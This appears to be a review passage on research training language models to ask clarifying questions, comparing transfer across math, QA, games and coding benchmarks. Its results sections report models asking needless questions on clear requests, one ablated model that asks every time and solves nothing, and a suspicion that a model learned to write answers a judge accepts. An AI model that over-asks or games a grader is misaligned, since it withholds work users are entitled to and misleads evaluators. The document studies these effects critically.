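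The results on AbgCoQA and AmbigNQ show how well the training recipe transfers when it is reapplied to a new dataset. After retraining on AbgCoQA, the model scored 0.724 for word overlap, compared with 0.638 for imitation alone. On AmbigNQ, it matched the correct answer exactly in 51% of cases, compared with 11% for imitation and 8% for the best prompting method. The recipe also worked with other starting models. Li and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B, and on PACIFIC the resulting model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. That gives a d' of about 2.8, compared with 1.8 for their main model, so the choice of starting model may matter a good deal for how well the trained model tells ambiguous questions from clear ones. Each figure comes from a single training run.

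### Mathematics problems with a piece removed

Both rates are easy to measure in mathematics, because researchers can delete a fact from a complete problem and test the model on both versions.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, used a language model to remove either a premise or the goal from existing problems. One original problem says that a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute and asks for its speed in inches per second. Removing the premise leaves a bicycle that is "traveling" at no stated speed, while removing the goal leaves the speed but no question. Three doctoral students checked 128 of the altered problems and disagreed with the model's "incomplete" label on only five.

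For training, they collected about 10,800 example responses from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, roughly half of them to incomplete problems. They kept only correct solutions to intact problems and clarifying questions about incomplete ones, and had Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without any chat training, imitate them. The prompt told the model that it could ask. They then repeated the training with only one kind of problem. These are the results on problems from MATH 500, a standard test set:

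| Training examples | Asks when a premise is missing | Asks when the goal is missing | Asks on intact problems | Solves intact problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 78.4% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 73.4% |
| Intact problems only | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Incomplete problems only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The model in the last row asks every time and solves nothing. It has learned to respond to mathematics problems with a question. A developer who measured only the hit rate would think it the best of the three. The result would probably be less extreme for a chat model, which can already answer questions before the training starts. Still, it is a reason for caution about methods such as AskBench's reinforcement learning, which also uses only incomplete requests. Learning to ask on the mixed data did not reduce solving ability.

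The behaviour also changes within mathematics when the problems get harder. On Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, the mixed-data model asked about missing premises as often as before (77.9%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 4.1% to 13.2%, so d' for missing premises fell from about 2.5 to 1.9. Perhaps the model sometimes mistakes a hard problem for an incomplete one.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version on both DeepSeek R1's reasoning and its final responses. This version asked less often, on 57.4% of problems with a missing premise and 1.2% of intact ones, which they describe as a dilemma between deep thinking and asking for information. For missing premises, the change looks mostly like a higher threshold for asking. On MATH 500, discrimination (d') is about 2.4, nearly the same as without the reasoning, while the threshold (c) rises from about 0.5 to 1.0. These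 values are rough because the 1.2% rests on a handful of problems. For missing goals, discrimination dropped from about 3.4 to 2.6.

In about 22% of the cases where this version failed to ask about a missing premise, a judge model found that its reasoning had already identified the need for a question.

### A test outside mathematics

Huang and colleagues stayed within mathematics, but Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) went beyond it in *Pause or Fabricate?*. Their method, GRIL, uses reinforcement learning on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. To make an incomplete problem, they delete one sentence containing a number and have a language model check that the rest is unsolvable. During training, a model that tries to solve an incomplete problem is told that its answer is wrong and may try again. If it reports that information is missing, it receives the deleted sentence and can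 then solve the problem. The reward for noticing the gap halves with each wasted turn, and the model is penalized for reporting a gap in a complete problem.

This differs less from Huang and colleagues' task than it may seem, but the difference matters because the model doesn't have to write a question or work out what to ask for. It only has to include the phrase "insufficient information" in its answer, an option the prompt names, and it then receives the missing sentence.

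On arithmetic word problems, a prompt that mentioned possible gaps raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's detection rate from 4.6% to 45.7%. Imitation reached 64.6% and GRIL 90.8%. On a test set with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, GRIL raised the same model's hit rate from 41.9% to 86.1%. The reported precision (the share of reported gaps that were real) implies that the false-alarm rate rose only from about 2% to 3.5%. Sensitivity (d') therefore rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, so within mathematics the training made the model better at distinguishing incomplete problems from complete ones and also lowered its threshold for reporting a gap.

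The exact share of incomplete problems in training seems not to matter much. The model detected 87.3% of gaps when that share was 30%, 97.3% at 40%, and 95.5% at 50%. Qiu and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates for these three versions.

They then tested the trained models, without retraining, on questions from two other datasets, with premises removed in the same way. One was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. They call the other CommonsenseQA, but the paper they cite for it is about retrieving public and private data, so it is unclear what kind of questions the dataset contained. Detection and final success improved on both datasets, and the smallest model's success rate on the second rose by more than 18 points.

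Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models have acquired a general awareness of when they lack the premises for an inference. Their test can't establish that, because all 1,055 questions in one set and all 1,170 in the other were incomplete. A model that called every question insufficient would have scored 100% for detection, and Huang and colleagues' ablation shows that such a model is easy to produce. The higher success rate doesn't establish it either, because a model receives the missing sentence whenever it reports that information is missing. The low false-alarm rate in mathematics makes it unlikely that the models call every question insufficient, but their threshold for doing so could have shifted on the new questions. Testing complete questions from the same datasets would have shown whether it did.

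### A rule that needs no training for the task

If the trained behaviour travels uncertainly, developers could compute the need for a question afresh for each request. INTENT-SIM, by Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, does this. It simulates several exchanges between a user and an assistant and measures how widely the users' intentions spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

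where p_i is the share of simulated users who mean interpretation i. Take the question "Who won the US Open?" If half the simulated users mean the men's singles and half the women's, the entropy is 1 bit. If nine in ten mean the men's, it is about 0.47 bits, and asking is less worthwhile even though the question is just as ambiguous on paper. (The shares are invented.)

Zhang and Choi tested whether such a score identifies the requests on which clarification would improve the answer. These are not always the requests on which the model is unsure, because a model that has no information about the US Open won't answer better after being told which event the user means. They tested question answering, English-to-French translation, and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The sources of ambiguity differ between these tasks. In a sample they analysed,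 all the ambiguity in translation came from words with several senses, while 44% of the ambiguity in question answering came from questions with several valid answers.

INTENT-SIM did better than other measures of uncertainty in four of six combinations of model and task, but the comparison did not include any model trained to ask. It also did not test a threshold for deciding when to ask. One of its two metrics lets the system ask about a fixed percentage of requests, choosing those with the highest uncertainty scores, and the other averages over all thresholds. A developer who moves INTENT-SIM to a new task still has to decide how often it should ask.

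How much clarification helped also varied by task. Zhang and Choi supplied clarifying exchanges written by a model that could see all the interpretations, to make the questions as good as they could. With these exchanges, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model rose from 37.3% to 47.9% on question answering but fell from 50.0% to 43.2% on translation. GPT-3 rose from 50.0% to 85.8% on the same translations. A rule for when to ask would need to account for whether the model can use the reply.

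One study, by Chen and colleagues, compared the method with a trained system, STYLE. It took the method from its 2023 preprint and called it ClarSim. Averaged over four search datasets, ClarSim found the wanted document within five turns in 64.6% of cases, against 73.4% for STYLE and 65.0% for a search that never asks. Search over several turns is quite different from the tasks Zhang and Choi had in mind, so this is weak evidence against the method in question answering. It does show that a rule without task-specific training can do no better than never asking when applied to a new subject.

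*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses entropy to make training data. Several language models answer the same query, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups (the same formula, with p_i now the share of answers in group i) indicates whether the query needs clarification. Another model separately judges whether the query lacks something essential, and a further model decides when the two signals disagree. The resulting labels train a single model, which then runs without the others.

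This means people don't have to label ambiguous requests, as CIGAsk's bonus requires, and developers could generate such labels for many subjects at once. But models can disagree because some of them lack the knowledge to answer, and no reply from the user would fix that. The second judge is there partly to catch such cases. Yang and colleagues use an entropy threshold of 0.45 for every dataset. With five models and natural logarithms, a single dissenting answer gives an entropy of 0.50, which is enough to mark a query as unclear. The threshold and the number of models therefore help determine how readily the trained model will ask.

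## The same trained model on a different type of task

### From coding to questions about stories

Wu and colleagues trained a model to help with programming and then tested the same weights on questions about short stories. This is a bigger change than any in the previous section, because the model was trained to find out what a program should do and then had to recognise that a question could mean two things.

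The trained model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained further with the whole-conversation reward. The test used Abg-CoQA, whose annotators had marked each question as ambiguous or clear. The prompt contained a story, a question and a request for help answering it, with no mention of ambiguity. In one story, a child goes to the zoo with grandparents, then goes home and has dinner with them. "Where did they go when they left?" could be about leaving the zoo or about the grandparents leaving the child.

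The first three columns of figures below come from Wu and colleagues' results, and the last two are calculated from them with the formulas given earlier. A higher c means that a model asks less readily.

| | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on clear questions | Balanced accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.3% | 9.6% | 53.3% | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| The same model, trained on coding | 52.8% | 27.7% | 62.6% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
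| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 55.5% | 0.69 | 1.36 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model carries its collaborative strategies beyond the domain it trained in. It asks for clarification on about three times as many ambiguous questions as it did before training, but also on nearly three times as many clear ones, so the share of clear questions it answers directly falls from 90.4% to 72.3%.

A lower threshold for asking accounts for most of the extra questions. If the original model had used the trained model's threshold but kept its own d' of 0.32, it would have asked on about 46% of the ambiguous questions and 34% of the clear ones. The trained model asked on more of the ambiguous questions and fewer of the clear ones than that, so it seems to have also become better at telling them apart, though only to about GPT-4o's level. With the trained model's threshold, GPT-4o would have asked on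 about 53% of the ambiguous questions and 27% of the clear ones, almost exactly the trained model's rates.

The improvement in discrimination is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 123 ambiguous questions, where the original model asked for clarification on 20 and the trained model on 65. With that few questions, the 0.34 rise in d' has a standard error of roughly 0.19 if the two models' results are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. The drop in the threshold is about nine standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

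Wu and colleagues also report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Each F1 score combines the share of questions of that kind that the model recognised with the share of its classifications of that kind that were right. Macro F1 rose only from 53.3 to 55.1, below GPT-4o's 56.6. Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 depends on the mix of questions, and the three scores are consistent with a test set in which about 11% of questions are ambiguous. On such a set, about four in five of the trained model's clarifying questions would be unnecessary. It would choose correctly between asking and answering 70% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model and 89% for a model that never asks.

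Some of the change may come from a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) that tells the assistant always to ask when a message is unclear. Wu and colleagues wrote this prompt but don't say whether they used it in this test, or for which models. They also left out a useful baseline, the original model with instructions to be proactive. In their coding test, such instructions raised the original model's interactivity rating from 22 to 34 out of 100, and training raised it to 52. The share of coding problems solved rose much less, from 9.3% to 11.0% with instructions and 13.0% with training.

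So the training mainly made the assistant more inquisitive, and this carried over to stories, as one would expect from a reward that includes a judge's rating for asking relevant questions. The test counted any clarifying question as correct on an ambiguous item, so it can't show whether the model asked about the right ambiguity. It also measured transfer in the opposite direction from the one that matters most to developers, who usually have question-answering data and want a model that asks about code.

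### From mathematics and medicine to other subjects

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on incomplete questions in mathematics and medicine, then tested it on graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH). They also adapted QuestBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems by other researchers that each lack one value. In the original version, the model chooses a question from a list. In the adapted version, it had to write its own questions and answer by the third turn.

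| Test set | Subject in training? | Coverage before | Coverage after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | Yes | 34.0% | 83.0% | 42.2% | 73.0% |
| MedQA | Yes | 0.8% | 55.5% | 28.8% | 65.0% |
| GPQA | No | 15.0% | 83.6% | 9.0% | 46.3% |
| BBH | No | 29.7% | 63.3% | 43.5% | 61.0% |
| QuestBench-Math | Yes, but different problems | 37.9% | 83.5% | 32.0% | 53.9% |

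Coverage on the two new subjects, chemistry and physics, ended up about as high as on the two familiar ones. The model therefore learned more than how to ask for a patient's age or the value of a variable. Asking for those specific details seemed the part of the training least likely to transfer.

Prompting alone can produce part of this gain. Zhao and colleagues also tested the original model with a prompt to take an expert's view and ask for key missing information before answering. On GPQA, the prompt raised coverage from 15.0% to 56.4%, more than half of the improvement from training. On Math500 it made no difference (33.8% against 34.0%), so the trained model's advantage over the prompt was larger in a subject it had practised.

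The test may also be easier than it looks. The same procedure removed details from the training questions and from the GPQA and BBH questions, so a model that learned to spot traces of such editing would do well on all of them. QuestBench-Math avoids this problem, but it is mathematics again. As in Qiu and colleagues' test outside mathematics, every request has something missing, so a model that asked about everything would get higher coverage on every row. The only check on unnecessary questions is how often the model kept asking after it had resolved every point. That happened in 3.7% of the GPQA tasks, 6.8% of the BBH tasks and 9.7% of the QuestBench tasks, compared with 0.5% on QuestBench before training.

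Some of the accuracy figures are hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues also tested their models on complete questions in a single turn. On GPQA, the model scored 30.9% before training. A second version, trained on requests containing false claims, scored 78.1%, higher than GPT-4.1's 70.1%. It also scored 99.2% on MedQA, compared with 65.3% for the original model. Practice with mathematics and medicine should not teach a small model that much graduate science. The models may have learned to write answers that the judge accepts, because the same judge model set the rewards in training and graded the tests. Other judges agreed with it on final answers in a sample of dialogues about missing information, but Zhao and colleagues report no such check for the complete questions. The size of the coverage gains is also in doubt, because coverage depends on the same judge.

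### From missing information to false claims

That second version was trained on requests that were complete but contained confident errors. In one example, the user states that metformin, a diabetes drug, works mainly by making the pancreas release insulin, and asks why it so rarely causes low blood sugar. In fact, the drug mainly reduces the liver's glucose production. The rubric lists the false claim, and the model must correct it before answering. Zhao and colleagues tested each version on both kinds of request, which is another kind of transfer test.

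| Trained on | Coverage, missing information | Needless questions, missing information | Coverage, false claims | Needless questions, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.4% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| Missing information | 67.9% | 3.0% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| False claims | 80.7% | 14.1% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

Here "needless questions" is the share of tasks in which the model asked at least one more question after every point had been settled.

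Each version did well on the type of request it had not been trained on. On missing information, the version trained on false claims had higher coverage than the version trained on missing information, and nearly the same accuracy (61.7% against 61.5%). On false claims, the version trained on missing information was more accurate than the one trained on false claims (62.8% against 54.8%). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a transferable policy of asking or correcting before answering.

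A simpler habit of holding back and questioning the request could also produce much of this pattern. Both versions learn this habit because they lose the most reward for answering too early. The version trained on false claims learned it more strongly, and it kept asking in almost half of the tasks of the type it was trained on.

The results under a stricter protocol fit this explanation. The protocol allows one turn for clarification and one for the answer, so persistence no longer helps and the model has to raise the right points at once. Under this protocol, each specialist did better than the other on the type of request it was trained on. On missing information, coverage was 50.1% for the specialist and 42.4% for the other version. On false claims, it was 77.8% for the specialist and 50.7% for the other version. Both versions still did far better than the original model, which reached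 12.9% on missing information and 19.6% on false claims. Holding back an answer seems to transfer almost completely between the two kinds of request, while knowing what to raise transfers only in part.

### From exam questions to instructions for an agent

Unlike a set of incomplete exam questions, IN3 is a collection of instructions that people might give to an agent. Its annotators marked each instruction as vague or clear. In their paper on CLEAT, Huang and colleagues quote a vague one, which asks for a Python script that reads a CSV file (a plain-text table) and calculates the average. It doesn't say which column to average.

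Zhao and colleagues gave these instructions to the models they had trained on mathematics and medicine, and recorded only whether each model asked a question. The models had no tools and did not carry out the instructions, so the test changed the type of request but kept the same form of interaction.

The paper reports percentages without counts. All its percentages for vague instructions, across seven models, are multiples of 1/17, and all those for clear instructions are multiples of 1/8, so the test seems to have used 17 vague and 8 clear instructions.

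| Model | Asked on vague instructions | Answered clear instructions directly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 of 17 (64.7%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 82.4% |
| With the prompt to ask first | 10 of 17 (58.8%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 79.4% |
| Trained on missing information | 16 of 17 (94.1%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 78.3% |
| Trained on false claims | 17 of 17 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50.0%) | 75.0% |

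Training raised the hit rate and lowered balanced accuracy. The original model's d' is undefined because its false-alarm rate is zero. A common correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total, gives a d' of about 1.9 before training and 1.7 after. The threshold c falls from about 0.6 to −0.5. By these estimates, training made the model much more likely to ask but no better at telling vague instructions from clear ones.

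These counts are very small, though. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.09 for the five additional vague instructions on which the trained model asked and 0.20 for the three clear ones it no longer answered directly. The result also depends on the protocol. Under the strict two-turn rules, the original model asked on 14 of the 17 vague instructions and answered all 8 clear ones directly, for a balanced accuracy of 91%. The version trained on missing information asked on 15 and answered only 4 of the clear ones directly, for 69%. Both protocols used the same 25 instructions, so they aren't independent evidence, but training lowered balanced accuracy in both.

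Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, describing it as a cautious bias that developers can tune to how much interruption users will tolerate. They treat direct answers to clear instructions as a secondary measure of efficiency. That is defensible if missing a gap does far more harm than asking a needless question. But in this test the original model already asked about most vague instructions, and it asked no questions when the instructions were clear.

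The behaviour on clear instructions is surprising. The version trained on missing information answered 93.6% of complete MedQA questions correctly in a single turn. A question in place of an answer would presumably count as wrong, so it can have asked on at most 6.4% of them. Yet it asked on three of the eight clear instructions. A dialogue of several turns may invite more questions than a single turn does. The model may also have learned to recognise a complete exam question by its list of options or given quantities, which an instruction to an agent lacks. Almost any such instruction leaves out some detail, such as the format of a report, that a model trained to look for gaps could ask about.

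### From one game with a user to another

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets up eight games in which a model interacts with a simulated user, and trains on five of them. In Travel, the model finds out the user's preferences and recommends a booking. In Turtle, it questions the user to work out the hidden twist in a story. The other three training games involve guessing a rule that transforms numbers, serving customers through tools, and persuading the user of a claim.

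Three games were kept for testing. In Intention, the user gives a vague instruction and the model earns credit for each missing detail it uncovers. In Telepathy, the model has to guess what the user is thinking of. Search is ordinary question answering with a search engine and doesn't involve asking the user anything.

The models first learned to imitate GPT-4o's dialogues from the five training games and were then trained with GRPO. Qian and colleagues tried four reward schemes, which divide credit among the turns differently. The table shows the scores of the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, before training and the range of its scores after training under the four schemes.

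| Game | Used in training? | Before training | After training, four schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Yes | 0.141 | 0.446 to 0.509 |
| Turtle | Yes | 0.085 | 0.142 to 0.184 |
| Number rules | Yes | 0.077 | 0.231 to 0.397 |
| Customer service | Yes | 0.036 | 0.133 to 0.200 |
| Persuasion | Yes | 0.405 | 0.452 to 0.579 |
| Intention | No | 1.740 | 1.598 to 1.808 |
| Telepathy | No | 0.488 | 0.463 to 0.634 |
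| Search | No | 0.856 | 0.840 to 0.864 |

Training improved the score in all five training games under every scheme. In each of the three new games, some schemes did better than the original model and others did worse or no better. On Intention, the game closest to clarification as defined here, the four schemes average 1.71, slightly below the original model's 1.74. On Telepathy, two of the four trained versions did better than the original model, but the test has only 41 items. The original model guessed 20 of them, and the trained versions guessed 25, 26, 19 and 20.

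Qian and colleagues emphasise that their models beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on average over all eight games. That average is a poor measure of transfer because it weights each game by its number of test tasks, and only 206 of the 1,010 tasks come from the three new games, while 471 come from Travel. Qian and colleagues also report that training kept the models engaged for longer. The 4-billion-parameter model earned its last reward of a conversation after 2.3 turns on average before training and 6.1 under the best training scheme, but this average also includes the training games.

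In a further test, people replaced the user simulated by GPT-4o in Telepathy, and the trained 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.610 to 0.780. The rise reflects more helpful users, who gave hints where GPT-4o tended to say only yes, no or maybe. It isn't evidence that the training transferred, because the original model didn't play with people.

*MIMESIS* (2026) follows the same plan, with five training environments and three new ones, but it mainly compares simulators. Agents trained with a purpose-built simulated user had higher aggregate scores than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and this held when they were tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. This result supports transfer to new users, but it doesn't show whether the training transfers to new tasks.

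The CLEAT results are more favourable. Huang and colleagues report the best average score in all ten of their settings, but in eight of these the model had trained on tasks of the same kind, so those results show that the training method works in several settings. On IN3, for example, the trained model judged correctly whether to ask in 84.0% of cases, compared with 65.7% before training. For the games, they trained the model only on Travel and Turtle, then tested the same weights on Intention and Telepathy. The scores below are averages of three runs with Qwen3-4B. The Intention scores are sums of credits and can exceed 100.

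| Method | Travel (training) | Turtle (training) | Intention (new) | Telepathy (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.7 | 18.0 | 185.5 | 49.1 |
| ReAct, a prompting method | 28.7 | 19.9 | 192.2 | 53.7 |
| Imitation | 50.5 | 27.9 | 198.3 | 39.0 |
| GRPO | 42.3 | 29.0 | 196.4 | 54.9 |
| CLEAT | 63.7 | 29.8 | 209.2 | 57.7 |

CLEAT more than doubled the Travel score, but on the new games it gained 13% on Intention and 8.6 points on Telepathy. If the test used the same 41 Telepathy items as UserRL, 8.6 points is about three and a half more correct guesses. Its lead over the prompting method was smaller, at four points. CLEAT still came first on both new games, and its lead over the model without training was larger than the variation between runs, which was about 2 to 3 points on Telepathy.

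It is less clear which part of the system made the behaviour transfer, because CLEAT's controller stays active during testing and can still make the agent ask a question from its fixed list. In Travel, the score falls from 63.7 to 59.5 without the controller's decisions, so most of what the agent learned there is in its weights. Huang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for Intention and Telepathy, so some of the transfer to those tasks could come from the controller, which works much like STYLE's planner in search, or from the list of questions.

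Scores on these games are also sensitive to the set-up. Without training, the same model scores 1.74 on Intention in UserRL and the equivalent of 1.86 in CLEAT's version, which uses a different simulated user. That difference is larger than the best gain from training in UserRL (0.07). Intention also penalises a model for asking about several details at once, while AskBench's reward is highest for a question that covers everything on the rubric. A model trained with that reward might therefore do poorly at Intention because it combines its questions, even if it had identified all the missing details.

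### Imitation and reward

In the table above, imitation gave the second-best result on Travel and the worst on Telepathy, where it scored about ten points below the untrained model, equivalent to four fewer correct guesses out of 41. GRPO, which learned from outcomes on the same two games, gained nearly six points over the untrained model. On Intention the two methods tied, and both beat the untrained model.

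Telepathy and Turtle both require narrowing down possibilities by asking questions, so the demonstrations should have helped. Huang and colleagues don't examine why they didn't. A model trained by imitation may learn the questions that suit a hidden story and keep asking them when it should be narrowing down an object or an event. A reward for the final result penalizes questions that lead nowhere, so it should make the model less likely to rely on particular questions.

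Zhao and colleagues also compared imitation and reward training. Their imitating model, which had learned from dialogues about missing information, was better than the original at asking. But its score on HealthBench, a set of open-ended conversations about health, fell from 0.526 to 0.247, and its accuracy on complete GPQA questions fell from 30.9% to 27.4%. On BBH it improved from 50.6% to 56.6%. The reward-trained model improved on all three, to 0.606 on HealthBench, 49.7% on GPQA and 75.8% on BBH. The HealthBench result is the most striking because medicine was one of the training subjects, but the type of task changed from exam questions to conversations in which a person wants advice.

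These figures measure ordinary performance and don't directly measure asking. Zhao and colleagues give no coverage by subject for the imitating model and did not test it on IN3, so their comparison can't show whether questioning learned by imitation transfers less well than questioning learned through rewards. The judge had also rewarded one of the two models during training, so it might favour that model's style of answer. This is less of a concern in Telepathy, where success depends on naming the right thing.

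Imitation may still be a useful first stage. When Qian and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original models, scores levelled off early, while models that had first imitated GPT-4o's dialogues kept improving. This fits the problem that when a model almost never asks questions, a reward has almost nothing to reinforce. Training in two stages didn't reliably improve scores on the new games, as the range of scores above shows. But none of the four versions of the 4-billion-parameter model did more than one guess worse than the original at Telepathy, whereas Huang and colleagues' model did about four guesses worse after imitation alone. The two studies used different demonstrations and simulated users, so only a direct comparison could establish whether the reinforcement learning stage reverses the harm from imitation.

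## Coding requests with missing requirements

The evidence on coding is indirect because none of the experiments so far took a model that had learned to ask clarifying questions in question answering and gave it code to write. Wu and colleagues tested the opposite direction, from coding to stories. Benchmarks show at which step models fail when a coding request leaves something out, and a few developers have trained models to ask clarifying questions about software tasks from the start.

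### What goes missing, and why the code still runs

A coding request can leave out several kinds of information:

- The intended behaviour. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user wants a list "organized". GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B, a much older model, sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking.
- The interface, meaning how people or other programs will call the code and what it should return. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, give the example of an unfinished JavaScript function that should fetch a user's data. The request doesn't name the fields to return.
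- Edge cases. The same request doesn't say what the function should do if the server fails to respond.
- The system to change. An instruction to delete "the old one" may fit several branches, files or servers.

A model can write a working program even when a request leaves out requirements. According to *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), when a requirement has several plausible readings, the model implicitly settles on one and returns a single implementation. When fixing a bug, a coding agent usually writes a script to reproduce it and reruns the script after the fix. That script depends on the agent's own guess about what the user wants, so it catches coding mistakes but misses wrong assumptions.

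Widely used coding benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP have well-defined requirements, so a model can do well on them without asking questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), all the models passed the tests on the first attempt much less often when the requirements were ambiguous than when they were complete. Clarification recovered part of the difference.

### Taking the behaviour apart with Ambig-SWE

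Vijayvargiya and colleagues built Ambig-SWE from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real reports from 12 Python projects that human annotators had judged complete enough to act on. They had GPT-4o summarise each report so that an agent would understand the general problem but could not solve it. On average, the summaries keep about 18% of the original words and 9% of the named entities. Real vague reports contain more error messages and code snippets than the summaries, so the gaps in Ambig-SWE should be unusually easy to spot.

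The researchers tested detection by giving agents either the full report or the summary, under three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear. The moderate prompt told the agent to check carefully for missing details first, and the strong prompt told it that success depended on having them. The table gives the hit rate and then the false-alarm rate, measured over the agent's first three turns.

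| Model and release | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 56%, 8% | 58%, 10% | 82%, 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | 19%, 0% | 91%, 24% | 90%, 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (October 2024) | 3%, 0% | 10%, 2% | 34%, 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 (2024) | 69%, 30% | 17%, 8% | 6%, 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 43%, 46% | 91%, 95% | 94%, 93% |
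| Qwen 3 Coder 480B (2025) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Llama could barely tell the two kinds of report apart under any prompt (its d' stayed close to zero), and stronger encouragement only made it ask about nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could tell them apart, but the strong prompt lowered its threshold for asking too far. Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly improved at discrimination, with d' rising from about 1.6 to 2.8 while its threshold barely moved. Deepseek asked less the more the prompt encouraged it, for no obvious reason. A prompt that works for one model can therefore hurt another, so developers would have to retest the wording when they change models.

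Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions until the researchers added a separate phase in which it could output only questions. It then asked about six per report and obtained more information than any other model. It can therefore write useful questions, but it seems to fail either to notice that information is missing or to decide to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute its behaviour to a rigid routine for SWE-Bench tasks.

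They scored the questions by how far the user's replies moved a numerical representation of the report's text from that of the summary. Llama scored lowest. Given a summary about a Python component that mishandles properties, it asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the simulated user didn't know. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the component was and what it did wrong, and got the file's location. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find, so Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information as Qwen with four questions instead of six. The measure probably favours models that ask more questions, because more replies add more new text.

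Models also had to use the answers well. Haiku and Sonnet 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 26.8%. Much of that difference is probably due to general coding ability.

When the prompt required questions, interaction significantly improved all six models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it achieved with full reports, the two Claude 3.5 models up to 80%, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages are shares of the full-report score, not of the gap between the summary and full-report scores, so they favor models that can already fix many bugs from a summary. The models had also been told that the user held hidden details. Without that instruction, a model that asks on 56% of vague reports would recover less.

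### Models from 2026

Every model in that test is more than a year old. Two papers from October 2026 test newer models, but neither repeats the detection test on full and shortened bug reports.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. The agent is told to ask questions, so it doesn't have to notice a gap first. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67% of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and GPT-6 Astra also helped to write the tasks and tests, which may favour it.

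The researchers tested two smaller models with and without the client:

| Model | Incomplete request, no questions | After questions | Complete requirements | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Without asking questions, the agents almost always failed. One likely reason is that the tests call the software through a fixed interface, parts of which the agent has to learn from the client. Misunderstanding the client was a smaller problem. When the researchers quizzed the agents on requirements the client had fully disclosed, the nine models got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong.

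In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a model notices gaps by itself. They used 419 underspecified programming problems from ClarifyCodeBench, each with a list of the questions a model should ask, and 80 complete ones. A model could ask up to five questions or write the program. Their method, also called CONTRA, involves no training. The model brainstorms questions over several rounds, and the method then tests whether the answer to each would change the program.

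In an invented example, a user asks for a function that returns the most common word in a text and doesn't mention ties. The model writes two possible answers to the question of how to break ties, such as "the word that comes first alphabetically" and "the word that appears first". It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it. If the two groups of programs disagree on any input, the question stays on the list.

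| Model and year | Needed questions asked, plain prompt | Share of its questions that were needed, plain prompt | Needed questions asked, CONTRA | Share of its questions that were needed, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 14.3% | 20.6% | 34.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 15.1% | 59.3% | 36.7% | 50.2% |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | 16.0% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 31.8% | 44.7% | 44.3% | 58.7% |

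GPT-5.5 rarely asked questions, but most of those it asked were good, which suggests a high threshold for asking more than an inability to see gaps. The brainstorming stage supports this reading, because the filtered lists contained about half of the needed questions on average before the five-question limit applied, compared with 19% when the models decided for themselves. The models can evidently produce many of the questions they don't ask. Fang and colleagues ran every model at low reasoning effort, so the plain-prompt figures may understate what the models can do.

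### Deciding which missing information matters

A bug report may leave out many details, only a few of which matter. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) estimated which missing details matter and trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for them.

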